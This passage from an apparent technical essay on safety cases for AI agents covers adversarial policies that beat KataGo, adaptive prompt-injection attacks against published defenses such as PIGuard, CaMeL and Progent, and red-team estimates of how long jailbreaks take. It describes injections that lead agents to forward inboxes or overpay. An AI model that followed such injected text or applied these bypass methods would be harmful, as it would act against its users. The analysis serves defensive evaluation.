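The 1% bound is still correct in this example. Even if the hostile counterparty succeeds every time, it raises the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But a hostile party chooses whom to meet and has a reason to return to an agent it can cheat. If it approaches the agent 200 times as often as each of the other 999 counterparties does, it accounts for one encounter in six. The manufacturer's 500 negotiations a year are worth an average of £2,400 each, so a fraudster who took the full value of 25 orders would use up the £60,000 that the safety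 case allows.

### Common failures and rare attacks

Tests with ordinary partners are still worth running, because most failures may involve no attacker. Suppose the agent fails with 5% of honest counterparties and with every hostile one, and one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile. If all counterparties approach the agent equally often, it fails about 50 times with honest ones for each successful attack. The failures with honest counterparties then do more damage in total, unless the average attack does more than about 50 times as much damage as an ordinary failure.

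A red team looks for ways to make the agent do something harmful, so an agent that refused every offer would pass. The same agent would do badly in Haggling, where merchants profit only if they reach a deal. But an agent that scores well in Haggling might still let a dishonest merchant talk it into a terrible deal, so gullibility and conflict need separate tests.

Adding hostile bots to the sample helps somewhat. Melting Pot already has bots that attack and bots that never cooperate, and the latter revealed the weakness of the prosocial agents. But these tests are static, because the researchers built the bots before knowing which agents the bots would face. A bot that always refuses to cooperate will not reveal that a particular agent accepts any invoice with the right heading. Finding a weakness like that requires an opponent that can practice against the finished agent, which is how researchers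 later found ways to beat the Go program KataGo.

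## KataGo: a superhuman player against an opponent trained to beat it

KataGo is a free program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. It plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won almost every game, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

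### Half the games against a copy

KataGo learned by self-play, which means playing against itself. Its developer, David Wu, explains the process in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search then tries those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. This combination plays better than the network alone. The program plays many games this way, the network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the cycle repeats. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

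Self-play produces very strong players, but the results say little about the worst opponent. Let $W(\sigma, \pi)$ be the share of games that an opponent $\sigma$ wins against the program $\pi$, with each playing Black half the time and a draw counting as half a win. The exploitability of $\pi$ is how far its worst opponent gets above an even score:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} W(\sigma, \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

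A program playing against a copy of itself scores one half on average, whether it is perfect or has a fatal flaw. Beating older versions is slightly better evidence, but it can still mislead. For example, a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors ties with its copy and beats an older version that always played scissors, but it loses every game to an opponent that plays paper.

There were reasons to hope Go was different. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. Some researchers had also argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rare among strong Go players. And self-play should find and fix any weakness that is easy to exploit.

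### An attacker with a single opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with adversarial policies, which are agents trained only to exploit one particular system. In their threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. KataGo's weights stay fixed while the attacker trains. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

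The attacker trained by playing against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. KataGo's search models the opponent as playing the way KataGo would, whereas the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo with no search and moved to harder opponents as it began to win.

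The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained an attacker against that version.

In the second attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a large loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until the attacker captures all of it. According to Wu, the network learned a rule of thumb for which groups survive that works for ordinary groups but fails for loops, which hardly ever come up in self-play.

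With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attacker beat it in 97.3% of games at that setting. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

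### Three defenses

A novice can learn to avoid the loop attack in minutes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of teaching a superhuman program to do the same, and trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives some of their results, with the original attack in the first two rows. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the defender.

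| Defense | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
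| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New architecture | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Known attack positions.** From December 2022, Wu had KataGo begin a small share of its self-play games from positions with loops. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and its win rate recovered to 92%. They don't give the search setting for that figure. The table shows their results for KataGo's May 2024 network at two search settings.

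The history of that network is more informative than the 92%. In late 2023, the researchers had two attackers that beat the latest version of KataGo. One used loops and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both to the training data, and by May 2024 the first attacker's win rate had dropped to 3% and the second's to 0%, at the same search settings. A developer who tested only against known attacks could have concluded that the fix had worked. The researchers then trained an older loop attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip). This additional training used about 0.7% as much compute as the May 2024 network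 and produced the attacker that won 75%.

The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, the final version of KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against. The process took about 6,600 GPU-days, mostly to find the attacks.

They then trained a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, under 5% of the defender's total, it won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits, again by using loops. It won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the defense helped when the program had time to search. But the final attacker from the nine rounds, which had much more training, won 59% at that setting. The defense also weakened ordinary play. The KataGo network it started from beat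 the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

**A different architecture.** KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighboring points on the board. Wu had suggested this might be why the networks misjudged large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Even without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

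The 467% in the table is high mainly because the transformer had so little training. The retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans. The result is still fairly good evidence that convolution did not cause the vulnerability. The researchers still suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

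### Go programs since 2024

All of these experiments used networks from 2022 to 2024, and Go programs have improved since. KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in average strength, and KataGo was already very strong on average when the first attacker beat it.

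*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which Ju, Wu and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, is the most direct attempt at the loop problem. It describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The test used 24 openings that already contained a loop, each played 30 times against the original attacker. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the new one. This is a big improvement, but the test was static, meaning the attacker did not get to practice against the new network. In a similar test of KataGo's defense, the attack succeeded 0% of the time before the attacker was allowed to practice.

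Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Loops can vary in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture, and there are too many combinations to add to the training data by hand.

### What a winning attack costs

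The win rate of known attacks was a poor guide to all three defenses. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much compute an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. In the notation above, the cost of winning at least a share $w$ of games is

$$C_w(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} \{\, \text{cost of training } \sigma \;:\; W(\sigma, \pi) \ge w \,\},$$

where $\sigma$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. For $w = \tfrac12$, the cost can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because an attacker could train an identical program and break even.

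A safety case could then make a claim such as this one about the program that went through nine rounds:

> No attacker who spends less than 2,000 GPU-days wins more than 5% of games when the program uses 4,096 visits per move.

The results in the table are consistent with this claim but don't establish it. A successful attack shows that an attacker needs no more resources than that attack used, while a failed attack shows only that a particular method didn't work. The safety case requires that any successful attack take a lot of resources, and no number of failed attacks can prove that.

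Failed attacks made the researchers' measurements misleading for a while. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker made poor progress, so the program at that stage looked robust. The final attacker beat all three of those programs, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

A red team can reduce this problem by trying many kinds of attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The settings that worked best against one defense often failed against another, so a developer who reuses the attacker from another study will probably overestimate the effort a successful attack takes. New methods can also reduce that effort. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses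 in a football-playing program without training an attacker. The method repeatedly altered the starting positions of games and kept those where the program did much worse than a reference player.

Even a correct estimate of the effort needed to find an attack doesn't tell us how much effort it takes to reuse. Finding the loop attack took about 2,200 GPU-days. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, then learned it and beat a top-ranked bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server without a computer's help, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's site.

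Suppose a dishonest supplier wants to find a similar weakness in the packaging manufacturer's purchasing agent and needs 1,401 GPU-days, the same as the new attack on the hardened KataGo. At an assumed £10 per GPU-day, that would cost about £14,000, which the supplier would recover after six fraudulent orders worth £2,400 each. If the supplier can start from a published attack and needs only 293 GPU-days, the cost falls below £3,000 and two orders cover it. The safety case therefore has to compare the cost with everything the attack could earn before somebody notices and fixes the weakness, and update the cost estimate whenever a related attack becomes public.

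### How much of this applies outside Go

Results on self-play from other games are mixed. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that an agent became harder for specially trained opponents to exploit as its self-play went on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a varied population of opponents generally made agents harder to exploit than a policy that had trained alone, but a dedicated attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although the researchers trained that opponent only once per agent.

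Self-play can thus make an agent more robust, but the agent's results against ordinary opponents don't show how much more. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that topped the online strategy game's public rankings for ten weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results are excellent evidence that the agent is superhuman, but KataGo had the same kind of evidence before 2022.

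More search may not always help the defender either. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that one kind of extra search made already strong agents slightly more exploitable in two small games with hidden information. One likely reason is that the search ran out of time before reaching a sound answer, and the errors added up over the game.

The KataGo attackers also had unusually good access, since they could query a fixed network as often as they liked. Anyone who can download a program or rent the same model has similar access. Against a private system, an attacker may have to rely on attacks that worked on other systems, as when the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one win. Limits on repeated attempts would help, and so would a defender that keeps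 learning while the attacker does, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as future work.

Go is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's win is the other's loss, so the attacker's aim is easy to define. In a game where both players can gain, an attacker trained only to hurt its partner may learn only to ruin the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this in a coin-collecting game. The attacker stopped collecting coins and every agent it played scored zero, so the test could not be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones. When the researchers required attackers to behave rationally, they found real weaknesses, including an agent that relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

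A supplier that refuses every order would be just as uninformative in a test of whether the purchasing agent overpays. But some adversaries want sabotage, so developers should exclude such sabotage only if their threat model justifies that.

Go is an easy case for the defender in one respect, because the attacker can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, and the rules never change. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, may have to read whatever text a stranger sends it.

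## Prompt injection: fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

An agent built on a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting an instruction in a web page, an email or the result of a tool call (a request the agent makes to another program), and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. For example, a supplier's quotation might contain an instruction for the purchasing agent to order ten times as many pallets. The user is honest and may notice nothing, because the agent often finishes the real task too. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get around the model's rules.

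Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by setting the structure of each command before adding outside data, so the data could not act as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this fix doesn't carry over to language models, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

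### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with ready-made injections in the emails and files. The test is static because the injections are the same for every defense. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent follows the injected instructions.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead let attackers revise their text in response to each defense. They tested twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of these defenses, but the new attackers beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

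Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to remind the model which text to trust or what the user asked for. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat the four defenses that try to detect hostile text, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

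These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, to find out whether each defense could be broken at all. A safety case that relies on attacks needing a lot of computing power, as in the proposal from the KataGo researchers, would need a separate measurement of how much they need.

### From 0.0% to 28.0%

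*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker against ten defenses and five models. The attacker does not know which defense is running and sees only whether its injections worked. It uses another language model to write the injections and has six rounds to revise them.

PIGuard removes sentences that it classifies as injections. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the agent, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in all 389 test cases, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of them, or about 109. If the 389 cases had been a random sample of future attacks, the calculation used for the 300 negotiations would have put the success rate below 0.8% with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who revises the text, because the revised attacks don't come from the population that was sampled.

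The attacker's success rate depends heavily on the model. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But the rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 1.8% with no defense at all, so the low rate is mostly due to the model's own resistance. A developer who tests a detector only on a resistant model learns little about how well the detector works.

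How much of the task the user leaves open also matters. PIGuard did worst on requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where outside text determines what the agent should do. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the whole task. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but a similar pattern appeared with no defense and with other detectors.

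He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference.

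### Limiting what the text can cause

Some defenses restrict what the agent can do after it has read hostile text. CaMeL, one of the strictest, uses two language models. One plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces this arrangement to the programmer Simon Willison. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every tool call. If the second model extracts an address from an email, the address keeps a label showing its origin, and a policy can forbid sending confidential files to that address.

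Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. ROPE (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a source the user trusts. DRIFT compares the agent's actions with a plan made at the start, but also has a language model look for suspicious instructions in what the agent reads. The table gives AutoDojo's results for these four systems and two text filters, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

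| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because AutoDojo does not let the attacker reuse an existing injection. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one. ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

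Filters are at a disadvantage because the attacker controls the text they classify and can reword it until the filter lets it through. Rewording does not change which tool the agent calls or where an account number came from. A filter has to classify every dangerous text correctly, whereas a limit on actions, like the purchasing agent's payment limit, caps the loss however the text is worded. DRIFT's results fit this explanation. It is the only one of the four whose attack success rose under the adaptive attack in the table, and Ma and colleagues point to the language model that reads the untrusted text as the reason.

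### Progent, step by step

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its design with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of the tool calls the agent may make. At first the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The policy model proposes permission to read emails, look up the account and send Slack messages. These are new permissions, so they need approval.
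3. The agent looks up the account name. The policy model proposes to allow Slack messages to that account only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads 20 emails, and one contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.
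5. The agent posts the summary, which the policy allows.

The injection in step 4 might also fool the policy model into proposing permission to send email. Progent guards against this with a rule. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, checks the condition. So no email, however it is worded, can add a permission without somebody's approval.

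The protection then depends on who approves new permissions. In the main tests, with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every new permission. They fairly describe this as a worst case, but automatic approval also removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% depends on the policy model rarely being fooled. With human review, attack success fell to 0%, although the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious address.

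Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, if the purchasing agent's policy changed ten times in each of 500 negotiations a year, an employee would still have to handle 300 approvals, more than one per working day. The employee might soon stop reading them carefully. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that tests of such defenses should measure how much the agent can do without human help, as well as how many tasks it completes.

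### What the restrictions cost

In AutoDojo's tests on AgentDojo tasks, Progent reduced task completion by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The loss was far greater on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent. With ROPE, it completed 43.3%, and attack success was below 3%. Restrictions derived from the user's request work badly when the agent only learns what to do along the way. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defenses can't support such tasks, and 33 of the 41 works it reviewed add computation.

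Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested Progent on a small open model. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, and the size of the drop depends on the model. It cut GPT-4o-mini's completed tasks by more than half, but Narisetty and colleagues cite a result in which an agent running OpenAI's stronger o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also needs security policies written for each setting, which may be a reasonable amount of work for a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day.

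### Attacks that remain

Progent does not protect against attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. The purchasing agent has to be allowed to choose between suppliers, so a supplier's text could persuade it to pick a worse offer. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests, reasoning that someone who controls a hotel's listing could falsify it instead. This is true, but the manufacturer loses the same amount whether a supplier manipulates the agent or falsifies its offer, so the manufacturer's safety case has to cover both.

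Permissions are also hard to write when a necessary detail comes from outside the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number is in the file, and Progent can't use the request to detect a false one. ROPE could require the number to match one in a trusted record or in an authenticated message from someone the user named.

Progent, ROPE and CaMeL all treat text that misleads a person as out of scope. If an injection makes the agent write a glowing summary of an unreliable supplier, the agent makes no forbidden tool call, but a manager may act on the summary. CaMeL is also open to side channels, in which information leaks indirectly, for example through whether a program finishes or stops with an error. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such channels.

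The purchasing agent's 5% limit on overpayment still holds in all these cases, as long as the payment system takes its market prices from a source the supplier cannot influence.

### What a failed attack proves

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave the same way whether or not an injection is present. Earlier training methods made models reluctant to act on legitimate instructions in outside text, such as a request to enter a verification code, a side effect that RAISED largely avoids. On AgentDojo, RAISED cut attack success against Google's Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell by one percentage point.

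All of these results are for fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attacker, which learns from its successes, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they limit their claim about RAISED to fixed attacks. This limit seems right, especially since MetaSecAlign, another trained defense, did about as well until attackers adapted to it.

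How much a failed attack proves depends on how often the same attack beats defenses that are known to be weak. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers between them succeeded every time. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new defense can be broken. If an attack that finds 69% of breakable defenses fails, the reviewer's estimate should fall to

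$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.31}{0.5 \times 0.31 + 0.5} \approx 24\%.$$

Suppose developers estimate a 50% chance that a defense has an exploitable flaw, and they test it with an attack that finds only 5% of such flaws. If the attack fails, the estimate drops only to 49%. Developers should also run the same attack on an undefended agent and on a defense that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defense is almost no evidence that the defense is secure.

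Narisetty and colleagues' test of the defense Progent has this problem. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. The evidence is somewhat better for RETA, a trained defense by He and colleagues, which kept the success rates of six adaptive attacks below 10% in their own tests. That evidence would be stronger still if other researchers had chosen the attacks.

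An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, under adaptive attack in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. A safety case that included only the 4.7% figure would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

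### When a static claim is useful

A static test can rule a defense out. In AutoDojo's tests, the fixed attack succeeded 51.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with Spotlighting, which is too high even before considering adaptive attackers. Static tests also take little effort to repeat, so a developer can run the same one after every model update to check that nothing has become worse.

A static claim can also support part of a safety case if the attackers it covers have no way to adapt. Someone who plants the same text on thousands of web pages, hoping that some agent will read it, may never learn how a particular agent responded. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks like this. For web pages that the purchasing agent consults, the manufacturer could claim:

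> Known injections, copied unchanged from a public collection dated June 2026, succeed on fewer than 1% of the pages that contain them.

The date matters because attackers will publish new injections, and the manufacturer has to repeat the test when they do. The manufacturer also needs evidence that whoever writes these pages can't see what the agent does.

The manufacturer can't make that argument about its suppliers. A supplier sees the agent's reply to every message and knows whether an order arrived, which is more feedback than AutoDojo's attacker had. It can also try again in the next negotiation. Against suppliers, the static result mainly helps estimate how often the payment limit will be needed, and the claim about fraud has to rest on that limit.

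## A misuse safety case: an adversary with a budget

The purchasing agent's payment limit works because money can leave the company only through a system that the agent cannot alter. An AI assistant that answers questions has no comparable control, because nobody can take back an explanation of how to cause serious harm once the assistant has given it. Its developer can argue instead that getting dangerous answers takes more time than the people who want them are willing to spend.

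Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out this argument for an imaginary developer. The counterparties are users who want help with large-scale harm, for example by writing a computer virus. Tests have shown that the assistant would be a real help to them without safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The top claim is roughly this:

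> With its safeguards in place, the assistant does not increase the expected harm from misuse by more than a threshold $T$.

The threshold could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.

### A novice with under $30,000

The adversary in this safety case is a novice, a person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. These limits form a behavior bound, like the limit on how hard the car in front can brake. Within the bound, the novice can word requests in any way, open new accounts, and copy or buy jailbreaks.

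The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check every request and answer. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and identity checks make it hard to open new ones. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks. If a jailbreak is on sale at a price a novice could afford, the developer buys it.

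The top claim depends on three others:

- The assistant can push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- The risk from that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

The claim about risk from the pathway needs the most support. The developer has to show that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, that this estimate is below the threshold, and that the developer can correct a problem within a month of noticing it. For the estimate to be cautious, the test requests must be representative, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the model must behave the same way in testing and deployment. Red team members must also be more competent on average than the novices,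 with at least comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed.

To support the claim about the red team, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards. It pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only for the answers they obtain. None of the contractors should own shares in the company. The team can attempt the requests in any order and learns whether each answer was correct, which makes its job easier than a novice's. It can also revise its attacks against the real safeguards, as the successful attackers did with prompt-injection defenses.

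### From the red team's time to a risk estimate

The red team tries to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. During the main test, team members keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. The developer then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

Let $E(r)$ be the number of days it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. Clymer and colleagues treat $E(r)$ as random, but a single value for each $r$ is enough to show the method. A novice using an assistant without safeguards gets $Q$ useful answers a day, so $r$ answers take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, they take $r/Q + E(r)$ days.

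The time-cost curve $p(t)$ gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends $t$ days on it. The model assumes that safeguards delay an attempt without changing it in any other way:

$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without}}(r/Q).$$

Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, the average damage from a success, $D$, and the distribution $f(t)$ of the time novices are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is then

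$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attempt needs 60 answers from the assistant, which takes 30 days at two answers a day. The red team needs an extra 70 days to get them past the safeguards, for a total of 100 days. Without any assistant, the attempt would take 150 days. Each year 1,000 people make an attempt. Of these, 200 would persist for at least 30 days, 20 for at least 100 days and 4 for at least 150 days. Everyone who persists for long enough succeeds.

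| Situation | Days needed | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 4 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 200 | 196 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 | 20 | 16 |

The safeguards prevent nine in ten successes even though a patient person can eventually get past them. But the red team measured only the 70 days. The figures for how long people persist come from expert judgment and matter just as much. If 60 people rather than 20 would persist for 100 days, the same safeguards would allow three times as many successes.

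### When everyone shares one bypass

A universal jailbreak is a simple recipe for rewording any harmful request so that the assistant answers it. If somebody posts one online, nobody has to spend the 70 days on evasion anymore. An attempt takes 30 days again, and successes rise from 20 a year to 200.

The increase starts almost immediately, because people who are partway through an attempt keep the answers they already have. Someone 50 days into a 100-day attempt has half of them and needs 15 more days instead of 50. In general, a person who started $s$ days before the jailbreak appeared finishes after a total of $30 + 0.7s$ days. Suppose attempts start evenly through the year, everyone gets the jailbreak on the day it appears, and the number who persist falls by the same proportion each day after day 30, which fits the three figures above. The number of successes in the next 30 days is then

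$$\frac{1000}{365}\int_0^{100} 0.2 \times 10^{-s/100}\,ds \approx 21.$$

That is more successes than in a year with working safeguards. A developer who blocked the jailbreak within a week would see fewer than two successes before the fix.

The safety case therefore needs monitoring and a fast response as well as a good test result. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. With the example numbers in their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough, but it is clearly too slow with the numbers invented here.

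They call the month an arbitrary placeholder and accept that it would be too long for harm that takes only a few days. The month begins only when the developer notices the problem, so if a jailbreak circulates privately for three weeks first, the total delay is seven weeks.

### Can a red team stand in for novices?

A red team can underperform because its members are bored, or because they want the release to go ahead. Suppose real novices would need only 35 days to get past the safeguards instead of the red team's 70. An attempt would then take 65 days, and about 63 people a year would succeed instead of 20. Bonuses and a ban on shareholding make underperformance less likely, but they don't show how good the team is. Testing whether the team can find a known hole in a set of safeguards would give more direct evidence.

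Even an excellent red team may be too small. The safety case compares the average red team member with the average novice, but it takes only one person to find a bypass and share it. Suppose each of 20 red team members has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, and each of 1,000 outsiders has a 0.5% chance. The red team then has a 64% chance of finding one that month, and the outsiders have a more than 99% chance, even though each red team member is ten times as likely to succeed as each outsider. Many of the outsiders may be hobbyists who mean no harm and just post what they find.

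Clymer and colleagues recommend a public bounty and continued testing because far more people can search for jailbreaks after release. This is sensible, but it means that the result of the pre-release test is valid only for a short time.

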